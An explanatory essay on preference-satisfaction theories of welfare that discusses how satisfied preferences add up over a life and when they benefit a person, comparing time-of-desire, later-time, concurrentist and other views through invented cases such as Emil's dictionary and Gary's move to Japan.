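# How preference satisfaction adds up over a life: the timing of rewards, lifetime welfare and the cost of replacing one life with another

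## Preferences, their satisfaction and the value of a whole life

Philosophers use the word *welfare*, or well-being, for what is good in itself for a person. On one influential account, welfare consists in getting what one wants. This is easy to apply to a single want. Someone who wants to hear a song and hears it is to that extent better off. It is harder to apply to a whole life, which contains thousands of wants that begin and end at different times, differ in strength and sometimes outlast the person who has them. Anyone who accepts the account and wants to compare two lives, or to work out what a person loses by dying early, needs a rule for combining these wants.

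Nora and Emil are two invented people who die at the same age, having had much the same health, money and friendships. Nora wants small things, such as a week at the coast, a good crop of tomatoes or a win for the village choir. She has about ten such wishes a year, and all of them are satisfied, usually within weeks. Emil's one wish is to write the first full dictionary of a language that has few speakers left. He starts at thirty and works on it for forty years, and it appears in print a month before he dies. Which of them had the better life?

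The question is what was good *for* Nora and *for* Emil. Linguists may be grateful for the dictionary for centuries, but that is a benefit to them. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, illustrates this with a man who enslaves everyone on earth to serve his own welfare. His life could be morally catastrophic and ruinous for the world and still go very well for him.

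### The preference-satisfaction theory and its rivals

In *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three kinds. Heathwood (2020) notes in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that this classification is now the orthodox one.

According to hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. A hedonist who wants to know how well Emil's life went will ask how the forty years felt. If he enjoyed his mornings in the archive, those mornings were good for him, and the finished dictionary adds only the pleasure he took in it. Objective-list theorists believe that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of beauty. Emil's life would score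 well on such a list, and would do so even if he had come to loathe the project. On the preference-satisfaction theory, finishing the dictionary was good for Emil because he wanted to finish it. (The literature also calls this the desire theory, the desire-fulfilment theory or desire satisfactionism.)

The three theories often agree about which things are good for people, since nearly everybody wants pleasure, friends and some understanding of the world, but they differ over why these things are good. Parfit illustrates the difference with deception. On the preference theory, being deceived is bad for people because they do not want it; an objective-list theorist replies that they do not want it because it is bad for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* supports the objective-list reply with an idea that goes back to Aristotle, that people want things because they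 already think them good. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, objects, drawing on Peter Railton, that it is hard to believe anyone benefits from things that do not appeal to them and never will.

John Rawls tested how far we should defer to a person's wants by imagining a gifted person whose main aim is to count blades of grass on lawns. If this person most wants to do that, with full knowledge of the alternatives, a preference theorist has to accept that a life of counting may be the best life available to them. Some philosophers find this conclusion absurd, while others find it only odd and think it presumptuous to tell the person otherwise.

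The theory owes part of its standing to economics. Early in the twentieth century, A. C. Pigou identified welfare with states of mind and used people's desires, expressed in money, as an indirect measure of it. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself, because pleasure is hard to measure and choices are easy to observe. Philosophers including Richard Brandt, Peter Singer and R. M. Hare defended versions of the theory in the decades after 1960.

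### Satisfaction is not a feeling

In this theory, a preference is satisfied when a person wants something to be the case and it is, and frustrated when it isn't. Unlike satisfaction in everyday speech, this doesn't require the person to feel contented, and on the standard view they need not even find out that the preference was satisfied. If Emil's publisher had lied to him, showing him a single bound copy and pulping the rest, Emil would have died happy even though his preference was frustrated.

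Lukas borrows a case of this sort from Joel Feinberg. Judy spends thirty years building an institution, partly for the good it does and partly for her own glory. A month before her death it collapses and she is disgraced, but her friends hide the news and she never learns of it. A hedonist has to say that the collapse did not make her life worse for her, because nothing in her experience changed. A preference theorist can say that it did, and can say the same of the deception in Thomas Nagel's case of a businessman whose family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, is a similar case. The machine could make someone seem to be writing a novel, but most people would want to actually write it.

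On Lukas's formulation, the good for a person is the combination of the wanting and the thing wanted, and neither is good for the person by itself. For example, a printed dictionary does nothing for the welfare of a neighbour of Emil's who never cared about it.

This definition has a consequence that Parfit finds implausible. He imagines meeting a stranger who is thought to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is cured without Parfit knowing. If satisfaction requires no awareness, the cure made Parfit's own life go better. He would count only preferences about one's own life, while Lukas accepts the odd result and counts every preference. Another remedy is to change the definition. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), Heathwood proposes that what benefits people is *believing* that they have what they want.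 *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* contains a stricter proposal, on which a person must be aware both that the thing obtains and that they want it. On either proposal, the stranger's cure does not benefit Parfit. The proposals differ about Judy, who goes on believing that her institution thrives after it has collapsed. On the belief version, the collapse does not make her worse off, so one of the main reasons for leaving hedonism is lost. On the awareness version, it does deprive her of a benefit, because nobody can be aware of something that is not so.

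### Wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means

A preference for something for its own sake is *intrinsic*, and a preference for something as a means to something else is *instrumental*. Most preference theorists count only intrinsic preferences, because satisfying an instrumental one can leave a person no better off. In one of Heathwood's examples, he wants to switch on his CD player because he wants to hear the Pixies. If the player comes on but no music follows, he has got one of the two things he wanted but is no better off. In another, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. The snow falls, but she has had to cancel her trip, so it does her no good.

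For Emil the restriction matters a good deal. Over forty years he wanted grants, recordings, reliable assistants and a publisher, and he got most of them. If every one of those successes counted, his life would contain a steady run of satisfactions much like Nora's. If he wanted them solely for the dictionary's sake, none of them counts, and nearly everything rests on one preference. (Real scholars are seldom so pure. Someone who spends decades with a language usually comes to want a good day's work on it for its own sake.)

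The restriction to non-instrumental preferences is popular but open to doubt. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, describes a father who badly wants to see top marks on his son's report card. When the marks arrive, this seems good for the father, though his wish may well have been instrumental. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* stays neutral on the matter, partly because instrumental preferences are difficult to tell apart from non-instrumental ones and partly because they may not exist at all.

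### How well a life is going and how well it went

*Momentary welfare* is how well a person's life is going for them at a particular time, and *lifetime welfare* is how good the life as a whole is for them. The two can differ. Bramble, in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, quotes Eden Lin's example that a typical eighty-year-old has accumulated far more welfare than a typical infant but may be no better off *now*.

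Many philosophers picture the relation between momentary and lifetime welfare as a graph, with age along the bottom and momentary welfare up the side. On the additive view, lifetime welfare is the area under the curve. Critics think the shape of the curve matters as well. Bramble rejects the graph altogether, arguing that lifetime welfare is the only real kind, so there is no momentary welfare to plot. That is a minority position. Most writers on the subject assume that people can have good days and bad years, and ask how these make up a good or bad life.

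Nora's curve is a fairly level line, a little above zero. Emil's is harder to draw because nothing said so far about preferences and their satisfaction determines its shape. It might stay flat for decades and rise sharply in the final month, or be high from the day he began.

### The simplest total

Lukas states the plainest version of the theory in three theses. Every satisfaction is good for the person and every frustration bad. The value of a satisfaction equals the *strength* of the preference, meaning how much the person wants the thing, and the value of a frustration is the same number with a minus sign. The value of a life, or of any part of one, is the sum of the values of the satisfactions and frustrations in it. As a formula:

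lifetime welfare = (total strength of satisfied preferences) − (total strength of frustrated preferences)

For a single moment, Lukas would list the preferences the person has then, note how strong each one is and whether it is satisfied or frustrated, and add up the results.

To add up preference satisfaction, we need to know not only that Emil wants his dictionary more than Nora wants her week at the coast, but how many times more. Parfit grants that the calculation could be done in theory, provided that the strengths of different preferences can be compared, and adds that the choice of unit doesn't affect the result. Suppose each of Nora's wishes has a strength of 1 and Emil's one great preference has a strength of 100. Ten satisfied wishes a year for forty years give Nora a total of 400, while Emil's total is 100 if his preference is counted once.

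The formula does not fix the size of a benefit until someone specifies what counts as one entry. Emil held his preference for forty years. If it were entered once for each year, it would come to 4,000, while Nora's wishes, which last a few weeks each, would gain nothing from the change. According to Heathwood, most or all preference theorists agree that a stronger preference yields a larger benefit, but there is less agreement on whether it also matters how long a person holds the preference.

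It also leaves open when Emil benefited. He may have benefited in the month the dictionary appeared, throughout the years he wanted it, or only while he both wanted it and had it. A theorist must also decide whether it was bad for him to spend most of his adult life wanting a dictionary that did not yet exist.

Theories also differ on which preferences to include in the sum. The best-known proposal leaves out instrumental preferences. Others include only the preferences a person would have if fully informed, or only those about the person's own life. Heathwood would leave out wants that merely dispose someone to act and keep those in which the person finds the thing genuinely appealing. A more radical approach is to drop the sum and ask which whole life the person would prefer to lead. The two methods can give different answers, because people sometimes prefer a life with less total satisfaction.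 Emil might well have turned down Nora's life if someone had offered it to him at thirty, and Nora might have turned down his.

The total also doesn't depend on the order of the years. Nora's would still be 400 if all her good years came at the beginning of her life, or all at the end. Some philosophers think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even when the totals are equal, so they consider the formula incomplete.

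Death raises further difficulties. If Emil had died at sixty-five with the dictionary half done, and nobody had finished it, the formula would give him −100 instead of +100. Theorists disagree about whether he could still benefit if a colleague finished it after his death. It is also unclear whether a single frustrated preference captures what he would have lost, since with five more years he would also have come to want, and get, other things.

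A birth creates new preferences. If each satisfied preference counts as a gain, a newborn with a good life ahead adds a large positive total, which might seem to offset the loss when somebody else dies. The question of replaceability is whether one life can make up for another in this way. Lukas's three theses do not settle this question, because they concern only the value of a life for the person who lives it.

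## When a satisfied preference benefits the person

When someone wants to be listening to a song and is listening to it, they benefit while they both want the thing and have it. Many other preferences are *future-directed*, such as Emil's wish to see his dictionary in print, or *past-directed*, such as the wish, on waking, to have thanked last night's host. A future-directed wish may be gone by the time its object arrives, and a past-directed one may begin only when its object is over. In either case the preference is satisfied, but the person never wanted the thing and had it at the same time.

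Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, explains why the timing of the benefit seems to be a problem for the preference theory. Dorsey imagines wanting, on 12 January 2010, to climb Mount Everest in 2012, losing the wish during 2011, coming to dislike the idea, and then having to climb anyway. If the climb is a benefit, a preference theorist has to say whether it made 12 January 2010 a good day or made the days on the mountain good, even though the climber hated the prospect by then. A theorist who cannot answer has no account of what makes a day or a year go well. Hedonists avoid this problem because they hold that a pleasure is good for a person while it lasts.

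Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, tests the possible answers on two cases. In *Singing*, Helen loves karaoke at university and doesn't care whether she sings well. She later loses interest, then takes up singing seriously at fifty. Looking at old photographs, she wants it to be true that she sang well at university. She did, but she doesn't know it. In *Living in Japan*, Gary is twenty-one, loves Japanese culture, and joins a Japanese company in the hope that it will post him there. By his late twenties he no longer wants to go. When he is thirty, the company sends him to Japan for two years, and he is neither pleased nor sorry.

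Choo thinks that Helen benefits at fifty and that Gary does not benefit at all. Helen's singing might have brought her other good things at the time, so Choo compares two versions of her life that differ only in whether she forms the wish at fifty. The version with the wish still seems better for her. Choo says these reactions are common but not universal, and most philosophers who write on the subject have considered only one of the two kinds of case.

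### The time of the object or the time of the preference

A natural first answer is that people benefit when the thing they want happens. On this *time-of-object view*, Gary benefits at thirty, and Helen benefited at university, when she sang well but did not care how she sang. The view also allows people to benefit when they do not exist, since some of the things they want happen before their birth or after their death. Few philosophers defend the view, but Choo names H. E. Baber as one who does and who accepts this consequence.

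Dorsey's objection starts from the requirement behind the complaint about objective lists, that a person's good must appeal to that person. Philosophers call it the resonance constraint. Dorsey argues that anyone who wants this for a life should want it for each moment of the life, and so should accept a stricter principle:

*No benefit without the preference.* A person does not benefit at a time unless they have the relevant preference at that time.

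This principle is known in the literature as the synchronic resonance constraint. It implies that Gary cannot benefit at thirty, when he no longer cares about Japan.

Dorsey therefore defends the *time-of-desire view*. On this view, if something a person wants happens at any time, it benefits them at exactly the times when they want it. Helen therefore benefits at fifty, as Choo thinks she should, and Gary benefits at twenty-one, nine years before he moves. A blog post, *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* (2013), reaches the same conclusion assuming that benefits occur at particular times, although its author is not convinced that they must.

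Ben Bradley's objection, which Dorsey quotes, concerns Kate, a pianist who practises hard all September for a concert at the end of the month and plays superbly. During the concert we might say that her work is paying off *now*, but it would be odd to say that the concert is making early September better for her. And if early September was good for her all along, it is hard to see what she sacrificed by practising.

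Dorsey's answer to the point about sacrifice is that Kate gave up evenings with friends, films and long dinners, each of which she wanted and would have benefited from. Those were real losses even if the concert more than made up for them. Whether early September was worse for her overall depends on whether, at the time, she wanted those evenings more than she wanted to play well. Dorsey is less convincing on why it seems odd that Kate benefited in early September from a concert that hadn't happened yet. According to Dorsey, this seems odd only because we are thinking of how September felt to her, and preference theorists already accept that people need not feel their benefits. But Bradley can object without appealing to Kate's feelings, because before the concert she did not yet have the thing that was supposed to be good for her.

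Bradley also has a more technical version of the complaint. He thinks that how good a time is for a person depends only on the valuable states of affairs that obtain at that time. If the valuable state is the combination of wanting something and getting it, and the two happen years apart, the state obtains in neither year. Dorsey replies that Bradley confuses what makes a time valuable with when a person is better off. Suppose someone wants in 2008 to climb Everest and does so in 2010. A time-of-desire theorist can say that 2010 is a valuable year because of what happened in it, and that the climber is better off for it in 2008. This is consistent, but it will not reassure anyone who already found it strange that a later event could benefit someone earlier.

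Richard Brandt raised a different worry, about what we have reason to do. His six-year-old son wants to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster, and Brandt thinks a parent planning for the boy's lifetime good can ignore this. Dorsey largely agrees in practice. At fifty, the son will probably prefer a detective novel and a glass of bourbon, so planning the ride would probably do more harm than good. But suppose a father knew his son would be indifferent at fifty, and could arrange the ride now. Dorsey thinks doing so would fulfil the boy's wish and leave him better off. Others will think it pointless, and Dorsey accepts that argument may not be able to settle the disagreement.

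The same worry arises about one's own past. Suppose that yesterday you strongly wanted to play the organ today, but today you would slightly rather not. On the time-of-desire view, playing would benefit you yesterday by more than it would harm you today, yet it seems silly to play for that reason. Dorsey replies that this is a point about prudence and doesn't affect the theory of welfare. A hedonist with a time machine could send a book of knock-knock jokes back to their twelve-year-old self, who would laugh harder at it than they would now. If it is sensible to keep the book, then prudence concerns present and future benefits, not the whole life. That may well be right, but on the time-of-desire view a person who sensibly leaves the organ alone still ends up with slightly lower lifetime welfare. Anyone assessing how good a life was, rather than deciding what to do next, has to accept this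 result or give up the view.

### No benefit before the conditions are met

The complaint about Kate's September can be put as a second principle, which Eden Lin formulated:

A person receives a benefit at a time only if every necessary condition for receiving it has been met by then.

For a preference theorist, the conditions for a benefit are that the person wants something and that it obtains. The benefit comes only when both are met, but one may be met before the other, so something that obtained long ago can still count. Choo gives the example of a lecturer who has applied for tenure and will get it next month but does not have it yet. Forcehimes (2019), in *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits*, uses a baby who will one day have a child but is not yet a parent. Similarly, Gary at twenty-one wanted to live in Japan but did not yet live there, so he had not yet benefited.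 Helen had not benefited at university either, because she sang well but did not yet care about it.

Lin supports this with an argument about chance, which Forcehimes sets out. If you are receiving a benefit now, the present chance that you are receiving it is 1, so the present chance that each of its conditions is met at some time is also 1. But if the future is open, the chance when Gary is twenty-one that he will ever live in Japan is below 1, so he cannot be benefiting then. The argument assumes an open future, so someone who thinks the future is already settled can accept everything Lin says about chance and still hold the time-of-desire view.

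Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, holds that satisfying a preference the person no longer has affects their well-being. Bruckner answers the objection that such a benefit comes too early by arguing that a future event can make a preference satisfied now. Choo illustrates the argument with Eve, who in 2025 wants to be pregnant in 2026, and will be. Her preference is satisfied in 2025 because she has it then and it is already true that she will be pregnant in 2026. Bruckner points out that other present facts depend on the future in this way. A shooting is a killing only if the victim dies of it, perhaps weeks later, and a prediction that there will be a sea battle tomorrow is true only if the battle takes place.

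Choo makes three replies. First, Eve does not have what she wants in 2025, whatever is true about 2026, just as the lecturer does not have tenure. Second, if it is enough that the object *will* obtain, it should also be enough that the person *will* want it. But then Eve's preference was satisfied in 1999, which is absurd, because it was already true that she would one day want to be pregnant and would be. Third, Eve wants to be pregnant, not for a sentence about 2026 to be true in 2025. If she did want that, her preference would be about the present and would pose no puzzle.

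The argument from 1999 is weaker than it looks. Choo asks why the wanting has to be present if the object need not be. The principle that there is no benefit without the preference gives a reason: a person who doesn't already want something is indifferent to it, but people can care now about something in the future. That leaves the first reply, where the two sides seem to mean different things by "satisfied". Bruckner counts a preference as satisfied if its object lies anywhere in time, while Choo counts it as satisfied only once the object has arrived. In ordinary speech, a wish comes true on the day the thing happens, which favours Choo.

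Paul Forrester, in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, traces part of the disagreement to how one describes the object of a preference. *That Eve is pregnant in 2026* includes a date, so on Forrester's assumption it is true at all times or at none. If Eve wants this throughout 2025 and is in fact pregnant in 2026, it is already true while she wants it, and there is no time gap between the preference and its object. *That Eve is pregnant* has no date and is true at some times and false at others. Forrester gives a case in which undated preferences like this are awkward for the time-of-desire view. Someone has a thing until a certain day and wants throughout to be rid of it, then loses it and from then on wants it back. What they want in each period is true at some time or other, so on the time-of-desire view they benefit all along. Yet they never have what they want while they want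 it, and their life sounds disappointing throughout. A defender could object that such a person wants the thing gone *now*, not at some time or other, but this puts the date back into the preference, and the defender then has to say that it was frustrated.

King (2020) argues that well-being researchers assume a person's well-being at a time does not depend on later events, and concludes that, on balance, we should reject any theory on which it does. Someone measuring Kate's well-being in early September, for example, would not wait for the reviews. A preference theorist could reply that these researchers are measuring moods and opinions, which are at most a guide to welfare.

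### Whichever comes later

The *later-time view*, which Lin formulated under the name asymmetrism, dates each benefit to whichever comes later, the preference or its object. Helen therefore benefits at fifty and Gary at thirty. A theorist who holds this view can accept that no one benefits before the conditions for the benefit are met, and still think that Gary benefits from Japan. Lin does not fully endorse the view. According to Forcehimes, Lin claims only that it is the best one for those who think people can benefit when a preference and its object never overlap.

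In its final form, the view also covers cases in which the preference and its object overlap in time. The benefit begins at the earliest time at which the person exists, the person has had the preference, and its object has obtained. It ends at the latest time at which the person exists and either still has the preference or its object still obtains. Forcehimes gives the example of a television viewer who, on Monday, starts wanting their country to lead the all-time Olympic gold-medal table. The country takes the lead on Tuesday. The viewer is bored with the Olympics by Thursday, and another country overtakes theirs at midnight on Friday. According to Lin, the benefit lasts from Tuesday through Friday, continuing for two days after the interest ends. If the viewer had instead cared for three days a month earlier and then stopped, the later-time view would also date the benefit from Tuesday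 through Friday. Lin thinks it would be bizarre if caring more recently made the benefit shorter.

Those two extra days are uncomfortable for the view because the viewer goes on benefiting from a medal table that has begun to bore them. This breaks the principle of no benefit without the preference. Lin defends the view by pointing to a parallel principle, that nobody benefits from an event unless they want it at the time it happens. Dorsey has to reject this second principle, since it implies that Gary would get no benefit at twenty-one. Lin asks why someone who believes in resonance can give up the second principle but not the first.

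Choo answers that the two are less alike than they look. Resonance is meant to rule out things being good for a person when they don't appeal to that person. Living in Japan appealed to Gary at twenty-one, though he was nowhere near the place, so a benefit at that age would be compatible with resonance, while a benefit at thirty would not. Lin could still say that a thing resonates enough if the person wanted it at some point in their life, and that the timing of the benefit is a separate matter. The idea of resonance alone doesn't rule this out. But people who became preference theorists because they disliked benefits that mean nothing to the beneficiary will find it strange to require no more than this.

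### Concurrentism, and what it leaves out

On *concurrentism*, people benefit from a thing only while they both want it and have it. In Chris Heathwood's example, someone who wants fame today but gets it tomorrow, when they no longer want it, has not had their desire satisfied. Gary therefore gains nothing from Japan. Forrester combines this view with the awareness requirement. Suppose you want a friend to get a promotion. She gets it without telling you, you fall out so badly that you stop wishing her well, and years later you hear about the promotion. On Forrester's view, you never benefited, because by the time you knew about the promotion, you no longer wanted her to have it.

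Concurrentism is simple and meets both principles. It also allows the size of a benefit at any moment to match how much the person wants the thing at that moment. But it has difficulty with preferences about the past. On this view, Helen gains nothing from having sung well at university, because she came to care about it only after she had left. Sarch (2013), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, discusses a case from Phil Bricker in which a man achieves every goal of his youth, then looks back in old age with disgust and wishes he had spent those years differently. Sarch thinks every preference theorist should agree that this makes the man's life worse. Strict concurrentism implies that the man's wish makes no difference, because a wish in old age about one's youth can never coincide with its object. Sarch therefore prefers a weaker form that counts past-directed preferences, though he recommends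 it only to those already committed to the theory.

Dorsey also objects that a great many preferences concern the future, and that concurrentists discard them all. This overstates the loss. If someone wants a thing for years and still wants it when it comes, concurrentists count it as a benefit from that day on. They discard only the preferences that lapse before the thing comes, and Choo is surely right that the number of such preferences can't show that they matter.

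The other complaint is that an event's distance in time shouldn't matter, since preference theorists already accept that events can benefit or harm people who never experience them. Choo argues for this by comparing time with place. Suppose a husband in Singapore wants his wife, an astronaut on the moon, not to cheat on him. If she does, this is bad for him despite the distance, and Choo thinks distance in time should make no difference either. Bradley once used an argument of this kind but later gave it up, because people have good and bad days but do not have well-being *at places*. Choo replies that whether a benefit has a location is a separate question from whether its two ingredients, the preference and what satisfies it, can be far apart. The reply is fair, but if distance alone never mattered, the argument would apply to Gary as much as to Helen, so something else must distinguish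 their cases.

### Choo's view

Choo infers from the two principles that Helen can benefit at fifty, when she forms the wish, because both conditions are then met and she cares. For Gary, both conditions are met only when he reaches Japan at thirty. A benefit before then would come too early, and from then on he doesn't care. Satisfied past-directed preferences can therefore benefit people, while future-directed ones that lapse before what they are for comes about cannot. Choo calls this *no-future time-of-desire*.

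Critics have called Choo's view ad hoc because it treats the past and the future differently. Choo responds that the difference follows from two principles with independent support. That seems right if one accepts both. But concurrentism also satisfies these principles, so they don't favor either view. The choice depends on whether it is good for Helen to have sung well, and on how much weight one gives the moon example. Someone who thinks that Helen merely has a pleasant wish about her past has little reason to give up concurrentism.

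### Benefits at scattered times, or at no time

Purves (2017), in *Desire satisfaction, death, and time*, proposes that Gary benefits at the *fusion* of ages twenty-one and thirty, meaning a single scattered time made up of the time when he wants to live in Japan and the time when he lives there. A class that meets on Mondays and Fridays takes place at a scattered time, and so does a football match with an interval in the middle. Helen benefits at the fusion of her university evenings and her fifties. On this view, there is no benefit at either part alone. Purves argues that the view is consistent with both principles, since the fusion contains both the wanting and the thing wanted.

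Choo finds this puzzling. Part of the class happens on Monday and part on Friday, so one would expect part of the benefit to fall on each day. Another problem is that Gary may not want to live in Japan at the fusion, because he wants this only during the earlier part. Similarly, a spectator who enjoyed only the first half of a match did not enjoy themselves over both halves together. If whatever is true of a fusion's parts were also true of the fusion, Gary would both want and not want to live in Japan at the same time.

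A more drastic answer is *atemporalism*, the view that benefits have no dates. Harry Silverstein thinks it makes no sense to ask when something is good for a person. Bramble, who holds that lifetime welfare is the only real kind, is also an atemporalist. Atemporalists can count both Helen's wish and Gary's without giving either a date. Choo objects that we constantly ask how someone's week was, that social scientists track people's well-being from year to year, and that it would be surprising if all this rested on a mistake.

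On a compromise view, a benefit has a date when the person wants something at the same time as they have it, and is dateless otherwise. Dorsey rejects this view because it would leave too many benefits without a date. Choo considers a version in which only preferences about the future that lapse before they are satisfied yield dateless benefits, and asks why a benefit should fall outside time when the preference and its object are both in time. A dateless benefit can be added to a person's lifetime total like any other, but it has no moment to which the additive view could assign it.

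### Preferences that depend on their own persistence

Gary's case may be less clear than it seems. Many preferences about the future are *conditional on their own persistence*, meaning that the person wants something only if they will still want it when it comes. Few six-year-olds who plan to spend their fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster want to ride it even if they no longer feel like it at fifty. If Gary wanted to live in Japan only if he would still want to, the condition failed and his preference was never satisfied. He then gets no benefit on any of the views, and his case is no longer an objection to any of them.

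Choo replies that if all future-directed preferences are conditional in this way, then those that have lapsed are never satisfied, so nobody benefits from them, which is what Choo has been arguing. If some are unconditional, we can suppose that Gary's was one of them, and Choo thinks that he still does not seem to benefit.

The supposition is hard to make, because wishes about where to live are so rarely unconditional that we may be reacting to Gary as if his were conditional. Choo's example of an unconditional preference is more persuasive: he wants to take care of his wife when he is old, whether or not he wants to then. Suppose that forty years later he no longer wants to, but looks after her well anyway. It is much less obvious than in Gary's case that the young husband got nothing he wanted. Krister Bykvist, whom Sarch quotes, says that preferences expressing ideals generally seem not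 to be conditional on the person continuing to hold them. For these preferences, the time-of-desire view is most appealing, and concurrentism and Choo's view are hardest to accept.

Philosophers disagree about whether ideals that people have abandoned still bear on their welfare. Sarch discusses a dying atheist who comes to want a visit from a priest after decades of wanting no such thing. Bykvist and Heathwood think that the old preferences should not count against the new one. Bykvist appeals to respect for a person's autonomy at each stage of life, and Heathwood compares counting the old preferences to the paternalism of an objective list. Sarch maintains that a preference theorist should be willing to count them. Counting only fully informed preferences does not help, because, as Sarch observes, informed people's tastes and interests change too. The speaker in the University of Oxford's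 *Past Desires and Well-being* sides with Bykvist and Heathwood against Baber, arguing that preference theorists must deny that people benefit now from unconditional preferences they have lost.

### Events after death

If Emil had died at sixty-five and a colleague had published the dictionary five years later, his preference would have been satisfied only after his death. This poses no special problem for the time-of-desire view, on which the colleague's work benefits Emil during the decades when he wanted the dictionary to exist. Parfit's argument about parents supports counting events after a person's death. In his example, a parent in exile never learns that their attempts to bring up their children well have failed. If the failure is bad for the parent despite their ignorance, it is hard to see why it would not be bad if they had died before it happened, since death only guarantees that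 they will never know.

Choo argues by elimination that nothing that happens after a person's death can benefit that person. The benefit cannot come after the death, because there is no one left to receive it. It cannot come before, because the event has not happened yet, and Choo has already rejected benefits outside time. The argument depends mainly on the second step, the principle that a benefit cannot come before its conditions are met, so it will not persuade Dorsey and Bruckner.

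The other views disagree about Emil's case. On the time-of-object view, he benefits five years after his death. Lin's version of the later-time view rules this out by requiring that the person exist at the time of the benefit, a requirement Forrester considers ad hoc. Concurrentists don't need this requirement, because the dead have no desires. On the fusion view, Emil benefits at a scattered time that includes a year in which he was dead. An atemporalist can simply count the satisfaction towards his life.

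Most people think we should respect wills and should not take the organs of someone who refused to donate them. One possible explanation is that what we do can still be good or bad for the dead person. Those who deny that the dead can gain or lose need another explanation, and Choo points to a later proposal by Dorsey that appeals to reasons of friendship. A friend's wishes can matter to us after their death even if the wishes were never about their own welfare, so our respect for these wishes is not strong evidence that the dead can still benefit.

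Anyone who thinks people can be harmed after they die also has to account for people who change their minds while alive. David Boonin, who bases such harm on frustrated preferences, offers a solution to this problem. *Posthumous harm and changing desires* distinguishes two versions of the problem, argues that Boonin has dealt with only one, and proposes revising the underlying principle.

### If Emil had stopped wanting the dictionary

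So far we have assumed that Emil still wants his dictionary when it appears at seventy. Suppose instead that he loses all interest at fifty, carries on only because of his contract, and is indifferent to the printed volumes at seventy. Suppose too that his original wish was unconditional, and that what he wanted was for the dictionary to be in print.

| View | Emil still wants the dictionary at seventy | Emil stopped wanting it at fifty |
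|---|---|---|
| Time-of-desire | Benefits from thirty until his death | Benefits from thirty to fifty |
| Time-of-object | Benefits for as long as it is in print, even after his death | The same |
| Later-time | Benefits in his last month | Benefits in his last month |
| Fusion | Benefits in his last month, when wanting and having coincide | Benefits at a scattered time made up of his thirties, his forties and the time in print |
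| Atemporalism | Benefits, but at no particular time | Benefits, but at no particular time |
| Concurrentism | Benefits in his last month | No benefit |
| Choo's view | Benefits in his last month | No benefit |

If Emil's wish was conditional on his continuing to have it, every entry in the right-hand column becomes "no benefit". If he never lost interest, the dictionary was good for him on every view, but the benefit lasts a month on some views and forty years on the time-of-desire view. The longer benefit is larger only if the size of a benefit increases with how long it lasts.

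## How much a satisfied preference is worth

Forcehimes assumes only that the size of a benefit matches the strength of the preference in some respect, and two different rules fit this assumption. On the *fixed-total rule*, a satisfied preference yields a total benefit equal to its strength, divided equally among the days if the benefit lasts several days. On the *per-period rule*, the preference yields an amount equal to its strength in every period the benefit lasts, so the total is larger when the benefit lasts longer.

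### Twelve units in all, or twelve a day

Forcehimes applies both rules to the television viewer who wants their country to lead the all-time Olympic gold-medal table. On the later-time view, the viewer benefits from Tuesday through Friday, even though they have lost interest by Thursday. Forcehimes gives the preference a strength of 12 and adds a second case, in which the viewer dies at midnight on Wednesday, still wanting their country to lead.

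| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total, viewer lives | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Fixed total, viewer dies on Wednesday | 0 | 6 | 6 | – | – | 12 |
| Per period, viewer lives | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Per period, viewer dies on Wednesday | 0 | 12 | 12 | – | – | 24 |

Tuesday and Wednesday are exactly alike in the two cases, yet on the fixed-total rule they are twice as good for the viewer who is about to die, because fewer days share the 12 units. The same kind of change can occur without a death. If a rival country took the lead a day earlier, each of the three remaining days would be worth 4 units instead of 3. Forcehimes finds this hard to believe. The rule also undercuts Lin's argument from chance for the later-time view. Lin's premise is that nobody is receiving a benefit now unless the present chance that its conditions are met is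 1. But on Tuesday it is still open how long the benefit will last, and therefore whether the viewer is receiving 3 units or 6.

The per-period rule avoids both problems, but it lets even a weak preference add up to a large benefit. A five-year-old reads a book about space travel and comes to want, with a strength of only 1, that we are not alone in the universe. Other beings do exist throughout the child's life. If the wish lasts until the child dies at seventy-five, one unit a day adds up to more than 25,000 units, the same amount a person would get from a year of having something they wanted seventy times as much. If the child instead loses interest the next day and never cares about the question again, the total is the same on the later-time view, because the other beings still exist and so the benefit lasts until death. Forcehimes objects most to this second result.

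The objection applies only to views on which a benefit can outlast the preference. Forcehimes points out that it does not apply to the time-of-desire view, because on that view the benefit stops when the desire stops, so the child who loses interest gets about one unit. For the same reason, it does not apply to concurrentism or Choo's view, on which nobody benefits from a thing they have stopped wanting. It does apply to the time-of-object view, which dates the benefit by the object alone. For an atemporalist, a benefit has no duration to multiply, so a fixed total is the natural choice, and there are no days to divide it between.

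Even on the time-of-desire view, a faint wish that lasts a lifetime comes to 25,000 units. Forcehimes accepts this as long as the person actually has the wish throughout, and uses a kind of argument that Alastair Norcross makes about headaches and human lives. Swapping a very strong satisfaction that lasts a day for a slightly weaker one that lasts much longer looks like an improvement. After enough swaps, the result is a faint satisfaction that lasts for decades, which must be better than the original if every swap was an improvement. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which swap made things worse.

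The fixed-total rule also causes a problem on the time-of-desire view. The viewer wants the lead from Monday to Wednesday, so each day is worth 4. If they had grown bored a day sooner, Monday would have been worth 6.

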